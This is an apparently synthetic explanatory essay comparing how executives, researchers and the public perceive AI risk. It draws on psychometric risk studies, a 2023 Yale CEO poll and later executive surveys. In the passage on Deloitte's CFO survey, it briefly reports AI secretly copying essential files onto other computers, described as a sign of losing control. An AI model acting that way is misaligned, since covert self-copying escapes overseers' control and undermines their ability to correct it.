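# Why business leaders and researchers perceive AI risk so differently

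## How people judge risk: dread, familiarity, control and worldview

Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be, which may differ from its measured rate of harm. Judgments of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) range from a manageable business problem to human extinction. Pollsters have rarely asked business leaders and researchers the same question, so it is unclear whether the two groups differ, or by how much, although much public argument assumes that business leaders are relaxed and researchers are worried.

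Psychologists have studied disagreements like this since the 1970s, mostly over nuclear power and other technologies that specialists considered safe but much of the public did not. Their work offers four possible explanations. Dread is the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable or involuntary, which makes it feel worse than its death toll suggests. Familiarity is how old, well known and observable a hazard seems. Perceived control is a person's belief that they, or people they trust, can prevent or limit the harm. Cultural worldview is a person's preference about how society should be organized. None of these explanations comes from research on AI, and psychologists still argue about how much any of them explains.

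### From accident records to rating scales

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use public records, rather than surveys, to estimate how much risk a society accepts. Starr plotted deaths against benefits for various activities, assuming that long-established habits show what people will tolerate. The points fell along two lines, with voluntary risks on the higher line and involuntary risks on the lower. Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those others impose on them.

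The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk is less clear than it seems. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, illustrates it with sailing one's own boat for pleasure (voluntary) and travelling on a car ferry (involuntary), but points out that nobody really forces passengers onto a car ferry. Some other quality might separate the two cases better. Accident records cannot show which quality that is. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's curves, named psychometric surveys as the other way to study such preferences.

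*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a design that became known as the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. The participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each one and others judged its benefits, giving the lowest item a 10 and scaling the rest in proportion. Everyone then said how many times safer each item would have to become, or how many times riskier it could become, to reach an acceptable level. Finally, they rated all 30 on nine seven-point scales.

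In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study almost unchanged in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Their average ratings for nuclear power and X-rays show what the nine scales measure, since the worry in both cases is largely about radiation.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 |
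| Immediacy of harm | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Control by personal skill | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 4.90 |
| Deaths | one at a time | many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Gut reaction | common, calm | great dread | 5.28 | 2.49 |
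| Severity of a mishap | certainly not fatal | certainly fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 |

On knowledge the two profiles hardly differ. On mass death, gut-level dread and fatality they are far apart.

Many of these scales overlap. For example, people who call a hazard new also tend to call it poorly understood. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions, each a weighted mix of the originals. Two dimensions were enough for the 1978 data, so each hazard can be placed on a two-dimensional map. The "unknown" factor combined hazards that were new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood, and it accounted for 59% of the variation in the averaged ratings. The "dread" factor, made up mainly of fatality, gut-level dread and catastrophe, accounted for another 21%.

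The characteristics that make up each factor vary between studies. Control and voluntariness were part of the unknown factor in 1978, but part of the dread factor in later studies and in the 2013 repeat. Anyone who treats dread and lack of control as separate causes of an attitude is probably drawing a distinction that respondents don't make.

A hazard's place on the map is supposed to predict what people want done about it. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the article that made the approach famous, Slovic reported that dread matters most. The higher a hazard scores on that factor, the higher people rate its risk, the more they want the risk reduced and the more they favour strict regulation. The 1978 data fit this reasonably well. The correlation between a hazard's perceived risk and the reduction people wanted was 0.66 in one half of the sample and 0.75 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect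 match. By 2013 the correlations had fallen to 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns received the highest risk rating of all 30 items, yet respondents on average wanted that risk left about where it was. With 75 people in one sample and an unusually environment-minded group in the other, this doesn't refute Slovic, but it is a good reason not to infer a demand for safety measures from a high risk rating.

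### Nuclear power, ranked first and twentieth

The best-known product of the paradigm is a ranking that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein obtained by having four groups judge the same 30 hazards. League of Women Voters members put nuclear power first, and so did college students. Members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people in Oregon, put it eighth. A panel of 15 risk-assessment professionals put it twentieth. The same professionals ranked X-rays seventh, while the three lay groups placed them between 17th and 24th. (It is tempting to see in the Active Club an early example of business people worrying less about a new technology, but 25 members of a local club can't carry that conclusion.)

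The experts seem to have been judging something different from the lay groups. Their risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with estimates of yearly deaths, against 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, calculated from the published correlations that dread and the unknown together account for about 50 to 61% of the variation in the lay groups' risk ratings and about 4% in the experts'. Nuclear power caused few deaths in an ordinary year but was at the extreme of both factors, so it is the kind of hazard on which the two ways of judging risk disagree most.

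The public and radiation experts continued to disagree. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that the public still saw high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste and much lower risk in medical X-rays and natural radon gas. Most radiation experts saw less risk than the public did in nuclear power and waste, and more in X-rays and radon.

The idea that people fear a technology because it is new has little support in the studies usually cited for it. In 1978, the simple correlation between a hazard's newness and its perceived risk was about zero. Nuclear power was an outlier on the unknown factor that year. By 2013 it had become more familiar and ranked only tenth of the 30 items on that factor, yet Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents still gave it the second-highest risk rating, behind handguns. Across the whole list, better-known hazards were rated riskier once dread was taken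 into account.

### Differences between hazards and differences between people

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, of the Stockholm School of Economics, argued for years that the psychometric paradigm explains far less than its reputation suggests. Sjöberg's 1996 paper *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* attributes its apparent success to a "statistical illusion". Fischhoff and colleagues averaged each hazard's ratings over all participants before analysing them, which removed the differences between individuals and made the data easier to fit. Sjöberg found that the model explains about 20% of the variation in perceived risk when individual answers are used. It explains even less of the variation in people's demand for risk reduction, perhaps 15% according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

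In Slovic's own data, dread and riskiness correlated at 0.68 across hazard averages. When Slovic and colleagues recalculated the correlation across individual people, one hazard at a time, the average dropped to 0.19.

Willis and colleagues accept the numbers and dispute the diagnosis. Sjöberg and others who worked with individual answers had changed two things at once, they argue. They stopped averaging, and they also switched from asking why people rate some hazards above others to asking why some people rate a given hazard higher than other people do. Those are different questions, and a model built for the first may do badly on the second with or without averaging. The figures that Willis and colleagues collected from earlier studies make the point:

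| Question | Data | Share of variation in riskiness explained |
|---|---|---|
| Why do some hazards rate higher than others? | Averages over a lay group | about 50–61% for 30 hazards; 76–79% with longer lists of hazards and scales |
| Why do some hazards rate higher than others? | One person's ratings at a time | 27–98%, with a median of 69% |
| Why do some people rate a hazard higher than others do? | One hazard at a time | averages of 22%, 24% and 29% in three studies |

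The middle row comes from an experiment that favors the model, because its participants saw unnamed hazards described only by seven of the psychometric qualities. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the two changes and found that each lowers the explained share by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) makes a more hopeful case that catastrophic potential and exposure can explain differences between people better than researchers had thought. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, used a method that keeps individual differences in the analysis. In their Swiss mail survey, how people perceived 26 hazards varied with traits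 such as general trust in others.

The reply therefore supports using the paradigm for its original purpose. Explaining why executives and researchers might disagree about AI is a different task, because it involves many people judging one hazard. The model is weakest in that case, as the bottom row of the table shows. Comparing group averages would remove some of the individual noise, so dread might explain more than 20% of a gap between occupations, but we shouldn't assume this in advance.

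The statistical argument does not answer two of Sjöberg's other objections. First, people may dread a technology because they have already concluded that it is dangerous, in which case the correlation between dread and perceived risk does not explain why they think so. Second, the list of qualities was incomplete. According to Sjöberg's *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), adding a sense that a technology is unnatural or tampers with nature considerably improves the model. People also mean different things by "risk". Those who think mainly of how bad the consequences would be give higher ratings than those who think mainly of probability, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a disagreement about the facts.

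### Control, and whose job the risk is

People tolerate more danger from driving, skiing or smoking than from industrial pollution or commercial airlines, and the usual explanation is that they feel more in control of the first three. That feeling can mislead people, most of whom consider themselves above-average drivers. Slovic calls such confidence dangerous in the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*.

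The evidence on control from hazard averages is unclear. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one regression, the hazards that people rated as more controllable came out as riskier. This hardly supports the usual view that control makes a hazard seem less risky, but the result probably deserves little weight because thirty hazards are too few to separate nine overlapping scales with much confidence.

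A clearer sign of control is the difference between how people rate a risk to themselves (personal risk) and to others (general risk). People usually rate the personal risk lower, and Sjöberg found that this difference grows with the control they believe they have. It is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. In the spring of 1999, Sjöberg's group surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about information technology. Respondents saw computer risks as mainly affecting other people, apparently because they thought they could protect themselves. The group had expected the two ratings to be close, as they had been for most technologies. Sjöberg also noticed that people seem to rate the general risk when they aren't told whose risk to judge. A survey that asks managers about their own company and one that asks academics about society could therefore show a gap in perceived risk because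 of wording alone.

Being responsible for a risk may have a similar effect. Sjöberg dismissed the famous panel of experts as generalists who could not have known all 30 hazards well, and looked instead at specialists judging their own subject. Experts in nuclear technology rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public did, but rated radon about the same. Food experts rated some food risks much lower than the public did, but rated those outside their responsibility about the same. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) generalises that experts judge risks much as the public does, except when managing the risk is their own job, in which case they rate it drastically lower. These studies can't show whether such experts know better or are fooling themselves. The finding matters a lot for AI either way, because many of the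 people with the most technical knowledge also build the systems.

### One feeling behind two judgments

Risk and benefit often go together in the world, since a dangerous technology with no benefits has few defenders, but people tend to judge a technology they see as high in risk to be low in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that this inverse relationship depends on how much a person likes or dislikes the technology overall. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) named the affect heuristic, the tendency to let one overall feeling set both perceived risk and perceived benefit, and reported the first experimental tests of it. In one test, putting people under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the inverse relationship, as predicted.

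Another experiment changed people's judgment of either the risk or the benefit of a technology and measured whether the other judgment changed too. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text that presented either the risk or the benefit of each as high or low, and rated them again. People who read that the risk was high lowered their estimate of the benefit, though the text gave no information about benefits. People who read that the benefit was high lowered their estimate of the risk. Only the text about low benefits left the other rating, perceived risk, unchanged.

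The experiment shows that one judgment influences the other. Efendic and colleagues note that it does not establish whether feeling connects them. People may instead reason that useful things tend to be safe. The 1978 and 2013 studies found no relationship between average risk and average benefit across the 30 hazards, but different people supplied the two ratings. The effect seems to occur only when the same person makes both judgments.

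The affect heuristic implies that an executive who sees large benefits in AI will also tend to see it as safer, without being dishonest. This effect is hard to distinguish from financial interest, since people who stand to profit from the technology have two reasons to like it.

### Worldview, and the trouble with measuring it

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky looked to society rather than the hazard to explain how people judge risk. They argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports the way of life they prefer. Calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for those who practise it. People who value free enterprise therefore doubt claims of environmental harm, which lead to limits on commerce. People who value established authority also doubt these claims, because they hear them as an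 accusation against those in charge. People who see industry as a source of injustice readily believe them.

Douglas arranged these outlooks along two dimensions. "Group" runs from individualism, where people fend for themselves, to solidarity. "Grid" runs from equality to hierarchy, where rank, sex or office determines who gets what. Researchers have struggled to measure these outlooks with questionnaires. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later for fatalism, starting from items in existing surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan lists two faults in these scales. The items within a scale often correlated poorly with one another, and the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, which left the theory unable to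 predict what that person would fear.

Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and collaborators replaced Dake's scales with two continuous ones, so that each person has a single position on each dimension. The full individualism–communitarianism scale has 17 items, including "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". The full hierarchy–egalitarianism scale has 13, including "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". Respondents state how far they agree with each item. Some items are worded in the opposite direction, so agreeing with them counts towards the communitarian or egalitarian end. In American samples, both scales consistently have a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1) above 0.70. Short versions with six items each do about as well.

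That improves the measurement but doesn't show that worldviews matter much. Sjöberg estimated that cultural theory explains 5 to 10% of the variation in perceived risk, less than half the figure for the psychometric model. His estimate predates the studies with Kahan's scales, so it mostly counts against the older scales. Kahan's items also grew out of American politics and perform worse in other countries. Someone who agrees that government interferes too much has practically answered a question about regulating AI already, so a strong correlation between the scale and support for regulation would be unsurprising. A correlation with the perceived danger of AI would be more informative.

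### What the four factors predict about AI

Surveys can test what each factor implies about executives (chief executives, other top managers and board members), engineers (people who build or deploy software or AI systems for a living), academics and the general public.

If dread drives the disagreement, groups that rate AI's overall risk higher should also find AI more catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The public, which had no say in whether companies developed AI, should therefore give higher ratings on these qualities than executives and engineers, who chose to work with it. Predictions for academics conflict. According to the original psychometric account, experts judge risk by expected harm and ignore dread, whereas Sjöberg's findings suggest that academics with no responsibility for AI will judge it much as the public does. If executives found AI as catastrophic as everyone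 else did but still rated its overall risk low, that would be evidence against the dread explanation.

Familiarity could lower or raise people's perception of AI risk, depending on what they are familiar with. If using AI makes people less worried about it, engineers and executives who work with it daily should rate its risks lower than people who rarely use it, and heavy users within each group should be less worried than light users. Knowing the arguments about AI's risks could have the opposite effect, since people rated better-known hazards as riskier in 2013. Academics who have read those arguments should then be more worried than colleagues who have not. A single survey question about how much people "know about AI" would not separate these two kinds of familiarity, so their effects could cancel out in the results.

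The perceived-control explanation predicts the largest differences between a person's own ratings of different risks. Managers tend to believe that skill can reduce risk, so if this explanation is right, executives should rate the danger of AI to their own company well below the danger to humanity. Engineers should be relaxed about faults in the systems they build but no calmer than anyone else about risks such as governments' use of AI. Academics who do not build AI systems should show no such difference. Members of the public should rate personal and general risk differently only where they think they can protect themselves, as Swedes did with computers. If executives are equally calm about risks they cannot manage, control is the wrong explanation.

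If worldview shapes how people judge AI risk, occupation should matter less than it appears to. Individualists and people who favour hierarchy should rate AI as less dangerous than egalitarians and communitarians do, among executives and engineers as much as among academics and the public. If executives lean towards individualism and academics towards equality, the gap between them should shrink when researchers compare executives and academics who share a worldview. A gap that stayed the same size would have to come from something else, such as their work or the money they stand to make.

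## Chief executives asked about humanity and about their own companies

Pollsters often ask chief executives what AI might do to their companies, but hardly ever what it might do to everyone else. The best-known exception is a June 2023 poll in which 42% of the chief executives who answered said that AI has the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The sample was small and the question vague, so the poll is weak evidence against the picture of relaxed business leaders and worried researchers. In other polls about AI as a risk to their own firms, executives mostly cited data security, staff training and competitors.

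### The Yale poll of June 2023

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polls chief executives at summits he hosts for them. Egan reported the June 2023 results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. Of the 119 chief executives who answered, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could do so in five. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". On a separate question, 42% called the potential catastrophe overstated. Only 13% called the potential opportunity overstated.

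The respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, but they were not a random sample. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, describes the summit as invitation-only. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, put attendance at 200 chief executives, so roughly six in ten answered. The 42% comes to about 50 people. The survey took place only weeks after Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many others had signed a widely reported statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

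The possible answers, as Egan reports them, also didn't cover every view. No option fit a chief executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years, or one who thought it possible within ten years but too unlikely to worry about. The "never" option combined a belief with a feeling, so the 58% may include people who shared only one of the two.

Even the published results conflict. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* has 42% saying that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% saying that it could not. CNN reported the reverse, with 58% saying that the danger was not overstated. CNN also reported that 58% thought AI could never destroy humanity. Those two shares add up to 116%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of respondents (about 19 people) gave both answers. Some of them may have had a smaller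 catastrophe in mind. On the magazine's figures, the same 42% could have given the worried answer to both questions. CNN had the results directly from Yale, which slightly favours its version.

### A possibility is not a probability

A chief executive who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity and one who thinks the chance is one in two can both honestly agree that it "has the potential to" do so. The 42% is therefore the share who thought this was possible, and doesn't measure how likely they thought it was.

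The same poll result could come from very different estimates of the risk. If the worried 42% each put the chance at 1% and everyone else put it at zero, the average estimate would be 0.42%. If that 42% each put it at 50% instead, the average would be 21%.

Press coverage made the answers sound stronger than they were. Chief Executive wrote that 42% "expected" AI might destroy humanity, and Taylor's headline described them as fearing it, but they had only agreed that it was possible. The 42% also shouldn't be compared with AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction, because it is a share of respondents and those estimates are probabilities.

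The poll touches on dread, because the destruction of humanity is as catastrophic and fatal as a hazard can be. But those qualities were in the wording of the question. Nobody asked the chief executives whether AI felt uncontrollable or involuntary to them, or how much it frightened them.

### Were the answers casual?

A sceptic could say that 119 busy people clicked on an alarming option during an online event and thought no more about it. The setting lends this some support, since the gathering honoured the filmmaker Steven Spielberg and, according to Chief Executive, one business leader after another gave examples of how AI was already improving their companies. Sonnenfeld told CNN that the poll results were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later, though, Sonnenfeld and Tian were criticising "alarmist fatalism" (along with optimistic hype) and writing about supply chains, drug discovery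 and drive-through restaurants. The chief executives also did not have to give a number, defend it or do anything about it.

Enthusiasm for AI is weak evidence of insincerity, however. Only 13% of respondents said the opportunity was overstated. If everyone answered every question, at least 29% said both that AI has the potential to destroy humanity and that its opportunity is not overstated, which is at least two-thirds of those who saw the danger. The affect heuristic suggests that people who see a grave danger would doubt the benefits, although "not overstated" is only a rough measure of how large someone thinks the opportunity is. It is consistent to hold both views, and Altman signed the extinction statement while running one of the leading AI companies.

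Careless answering would also affect both sides. "Could never happen" is a much stronger claim than "has the potential to", and the people who chose it had probably not studied the matter any more closely. It was also reasonable for chief executives who knew little about AI to defer, if they did, to the prominent scientists and developers who had just signed a warning.

The answers were most likely sincere but shallow. Many chief executives were willing to grant the possibility when somebody raised it, at a time when the news was full of it. Repeating the question would show whether the opinion lasted after the news coverage faded, but nobody seems to have published a repeat. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes the June 2024 summit as a discussion of business uses, energy supply, regulation and returns on investment. The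 results Fortune (2025) reported from Yale's September 2025 poll were about President Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve. The 2023 figures are now more than three years old and are not a reliable guide to what chief executives think today.

### The same technology as a risk to the firm

Later surveys of executives are much larger, but their questions are about the respondent's own organization. For *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, Beasley, Branson and Pagach (2026) of North Carolina State University worked with AICPA-CIMA, an association of accountants, to survey 1,735 people in the autumn of 2025. Only 13% of the respondents were presidents or chief executives, while 20% were chief financial officers and 15% were controllers (senior accountants). A third of the sample came from organizations with revenues under $10 million. The respondents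 were closer to a group of finance staff and managers than to the chief executives surveyed at Yale.

Beasley and colleagues asked to what extent generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) was a top risk "for your organization". The answers split fairly evenly: 23% put it among their top ten risks, 23% called it a top concern outside the top ten, 30% had it on their list of risks but not near the top, and 24% said it was not an important risk.

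Few felt prepared. Only 24% said their organization mostly or extensively had the talent it needed to integrate AI, 25% said the same of their computer systems, and 27% of their ability to comply with new regulations. Two of those measures concern readiness to adopt AI, and none concerns preventing it from hurting anyone. A later Deloitte survey came closer to that by asking 200 chief financial officers of large North American organizations about their governance of AI. In that survey, from the second quarter of 2026, 43% were confident in their governance and 53.5% only somewhat confident. Deloitte's introduction to the results mentions that AI can secretly copy essential files onto other computers. Safety researchers see that behaviour as a worrying sign of losing control over AI, while Deloitte presents it as a reason for better corporate governance.

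Among the 453 respondents to the 2025 survey who said AI was already changing their business model substantially, 69% called it a top-ten risk or other top concern, compared with 46% of the whole sample. They were also about twice as likely to feel prepared, and 73% saw a strategic advantage in AI, compared with 27% overall. This doesn't fit the simplest versions of the psychological explanations, in which using AI or feeling in control of it makes people less worried. These respondents were probably more worried because a company that depends on AI loses more when AI fails. A rating of risk to the firm depends on how much the firm has at stake as well as on how dangerous its managers find the technology.

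Beasley and colleagues did not ask respondents to rank different AI risks, but a companion survey from the same university included a similar question. In September and October 2025, NC State's Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Initiative and the consultancy Protiviti surveyed 1,540 board members and executives for *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026). Each chose three priorities from a list of 14 AI issues. The table shows how often they chose each one. A dash means the ERM Initiative gives no separate figure for chief executives.

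| AI issue over the next two to three years | All respondents | Chief executives (62) |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed for AI, and exposure to cyberattack | 31% | 29% |
| Integrating AI with existing systems, processes or staff | 31% | 52% |
| Equipping staff to get value from AI | 29% | 42% |
| Failing to deploy AI at a competitive pace | 28% | 27% |
| Lack of governance and accountability | 24% | 29% |
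| Large investments with uncertain returns | 22% | 19% |
| Poor decisions due to AI misuse or inaccuracy | 21% | – |
| Laws and regulations on AI | 20% | 19% |
| Disruption of the business model | 18% | – |
| Building AI into what the company sells | 18% | 21% |
| Falling morale and resistance to change | 15% | 6% |
| Effects on third-party partners | 15% | 5% |
| Investors' view of the AI strategy | 15% | 5% |
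| Damage to reputation from AI errors, bias or misuse | 13% | – |

People choosing three issues at random would pick each one 21% of the time, so the leading answers are not far above chance. The ERM Initiative's phrase "overwhelming prioritization" overstates how strongly the sample as a whole favored security, integration and skills. Chief executives agreed more, with about half choosing integration, but the sample included only 62 of them.

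The ERM Initiative also concludes that executives' main focus is "not on existential threats", but the list contains no such threat, so it could hardly have shown anything else. It also has no item for harm to the public. The closest item, in the last row, treats an AI system's errors or bias as damage to the company's brand. When the word "existential" does appear in these surveys, it means something other than human extinction. Beasley and colleagues suggest that organizations in fast-growing markets may see falling behind in AI as an existential matter.

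The Conference Board, a business research group, has the best sample of chief executives. Its *C-Suite Outlook 2026* anonymously surveyed 1,732 executives, including 771 chief executives, in October and November 2025. AI came first among the societal, demographic and technological factors that they expected to hurt their own businesses in 2026, which does not mean that they consider it the worst thing happening to society. Tonello, Jones and Campbell, who work for the Conference Board, report in *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026* that 30.3% of chief executives, 37.8% of the wider group of top managers and 39.2% of board members named AI. Tonello and colleagues attribute the answers to worries about uneven returns, missing skills, data governance and changing regulation.

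In The Conference Board's *AI and the C-Suite*, nearly 43% of the same executives named AI and technology as an investment priority for 2026, more than named anything else. CIO Dive reports that in the Conference Board's quarterly survey in early 2026, 60% of chief executives at Fortune 500 companies ranked AI as a leading risk to their industry, up seven points in a quarter. Over the same period, the share planning to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35%. By October 2026, Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reported that nearly four in five chief executives still considered AI a top investment priority for the next three years.

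This spending makes sense if the danger chief executives have in mind is losing to a competitor who uses AI better, since the remedy is to spend more. They would not spend like this if they thought of AI mainly as a danger to be avoided. They also have personal reasons to spend. Half of the 640 chief executives surveyed by BCG (2026), a consultancy, believed their job stability depended on getting AI strategy right.

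Chief executives can express fear for humanity and still treat AI at work as a matter of liability, security and competition. The surveys do not prove that the same individuals do both, because they covered different people in different years. The best evidence comes from the Yale event, where many respondents saw both a potential for destruction and a real opportunity. Wording could account for much of the remaining contrast, since each survey covered only one of the two dangers. A proper test would ask the same executives to rate both dangers on the same scale. The nonprofit Just Capital has at least asked executives, investors and the public about AI and society.

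### Harm that stays out of the accounts

Even an honest, well-informed executive would give different answers to the two kinds of question, because a risk to the firm and a risk to society are different things. If a company's AI system hurts somebody else, the harm appears in the company's accounts only when it costs the company money, through a court award, a fine, a higher insurance premium or lost customers, for example. Economists call the part that others bear an externality.

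If an AI system has a yearly probability *p* of causing harm worth *h* to outsiders, and the company would pay a share *s* of it, the company's expected yearly loss is *p* × *s* × *h*, while society's is *p* × *h*. Take a hypothetical company with $500 million in assets, whose AI system would earn it $10 million a year and carry a 1% yearly chance of doing $5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so society is $40 million a year worse off. But the company can't pay more than the $500 million it owns, so its expected loss is at most $5 million a year, and using the system leaves it at least $5 million a year better off. It gains even more if victims can't identify the company, prove their case or collect everything it has.

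Liability can make companies pay for harm they would otherwise leave to others. At the 2024 Yale summit, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said of the bank's voice assistant that "we are liable for the outcome of a question", whatever device the bank used to answer it. The bank therefore has a reason to prevent wrong answers that cost customers money. Regulation can have the same effect, but AI laws and regulations are themselves among the risks on the ERM Initiative's list.

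A company can lose no more than everything it has, so human extinction would be no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. Extinction would also kill its executives, which gives them a strong personal reason to care. But most chief executives run companies that buy AI rather than develop it. If Walmart stopped using AI to manage its supply chain, it would fall behind its competitors, and the chance of human extinction would barely change. Its chief executive could sincerely believe that AI might destroy humanity and still rank integration as the company's top AI risk.

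That defence is much weaker for the few companies that build the most capable systems, because their decisions could change the risk to everyone. Surveys of general business leaders provide very little evidence of how those companies' executives judge that risk. Only 11% of the ERM Initiative's respondents came from technology, media and telecommunications companies, and most companies in those industries do not build such systems.

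## Executives, investors, academics and the public answering the same questions

Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) began a series of surveys in which executives, investors and the American public answered many of the same questions about AI. Executives are much more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for society, but they aren't clearly less worried about its safety. The surveys have no separate group of academics or AI researchers, so they can test whether business leaders are relaxed but not whether researchers are worried.

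The first wave ran from late September to mid-November 2025 and included 111 executives, 98 investors and analysts, and 2,052 adults. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers a second wave in January 2026, and its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) covers a third in April. Each of these later waves included slightly more than 100 executives, about 100 investors and 1,000 adults. Most of the executives were top managers (91 of 111 in the first wave, 75 of 105 in the third), and the rest were board members or other senior managers.

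In the table, "highly concerned" means a rating of 8, 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A dash marks a question Just Capital did not ask in that wave or a figure it gives only in a chart.

| Question | Group | Fall 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be a net positive for society within five years | Executives | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| | Investors | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| | Public | 58% | 66% | 70% |
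| Large-scale job losses are the likeliest outcome for workers | Executives | – | 13% | 22% |
| | Investors | – | 10% | 20% |
| | Public | – | 30% | 30% |
| Highly concerned about AI safety and security | Executives | 46% | 52% | – |
| | Investors | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| | Public | 53% | 47% | – |
| Loss of control is one of the two worst safety risks | Executives | 21% | – | – |
| | Investors | 12% | – | – |

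The first question apparently offered no neutral answer in the first two waves, since the shares answering "net positive" and "net negative" add up to 100% in every group. Somebody who expected the good and the bad to cancel out, or who had no opinion, had to choose one or the other. The question also doesn't measure perceived risk, because an executive who expects large benefits along with a small chance of catastrophe can still call AI a net positive.

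The samples of executives and investors are small. With about 100 people in each of two samples, a difference has to reach roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less when the percentages are close to 0 or 100. That calculation assumes random samples, and these weren't random. The executives came from Gerson Lehrman Group, a company that connects clients with paid experts. Just Capital seems to have looked for people who make strategic decisions about using AI in organizations with at least 500 employees. Such people are probably keener on AI than executives in general.

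### The public sample changed after the first wave

From January onwards, Just Capital surveyed only adults who used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it, which excluded about 28% of otherwise eligible people. This screening makes the apparent rise in public optimism hard to interpret, although 34% of the remaining respondents still called themselves skeptical of AI.

In January, 72% of adults passed the screening and 66% of those called AI a net positive, which is about 48% of all adults. If 38% of the people left out agreed, the total would be 58%, the same as in the autumn. That is quite possible, so public opinion may not have changed by January. In April, 80% of adults passed the screening and 70% of those were positive, so only 10% of the people left out would have had to agree for the total to reach 58%. Public opinion therefore probably did improve between the autumn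 and April, though by less than the 12 points in the table.

Just Capital's June report on the April wave makes the trend look smoother than it was. The share of the public expecting AI to help worker productivity slipped from 60% in January to 56% in April. Just Capital describes a nine-point rise since the spring survey, from 47%, but 47% was the autumn figure. It also reports that the share expecting AI to improve job satisfaction rose from 36% to 50% over the same period, but that share had already reached 49% in January. Both jumps coincided with the switch to a screened sample.

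### A wide gap over benefits and a narrow one over dangers

The first wave is best for comparing executives with the public because its public sample was not screened. The next table combines results from Just Capital's first report with autumn figures repeated in its second report.

| Fall 2025 | Executives | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on worker productivity | 98% | 94% | 47% |
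| AI will be a net positive for society | 93% | 80% | 58% |
| AI will have a negative effect on unemployment | 74% | 72% | 57% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the environment | 34% | 56% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about safety and security | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Highly concerned about social stability | 41% | 58% | 48% |
| Highly concerned about the US falling behind | 26% | 32% | 35% |

Executives and the public were 51 points apart on productivity and 35 points apart on society as a whole. The gap on safety, which Just Capital defined as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems, was seven points and could easily be chance. In January the order reversed, with 52% of executives highly concerned about safety compared with 47% of the public (by then a screened sample). There was no gap on the environment in the autumn. Executives were more likely than the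 public to expect harm to employment.

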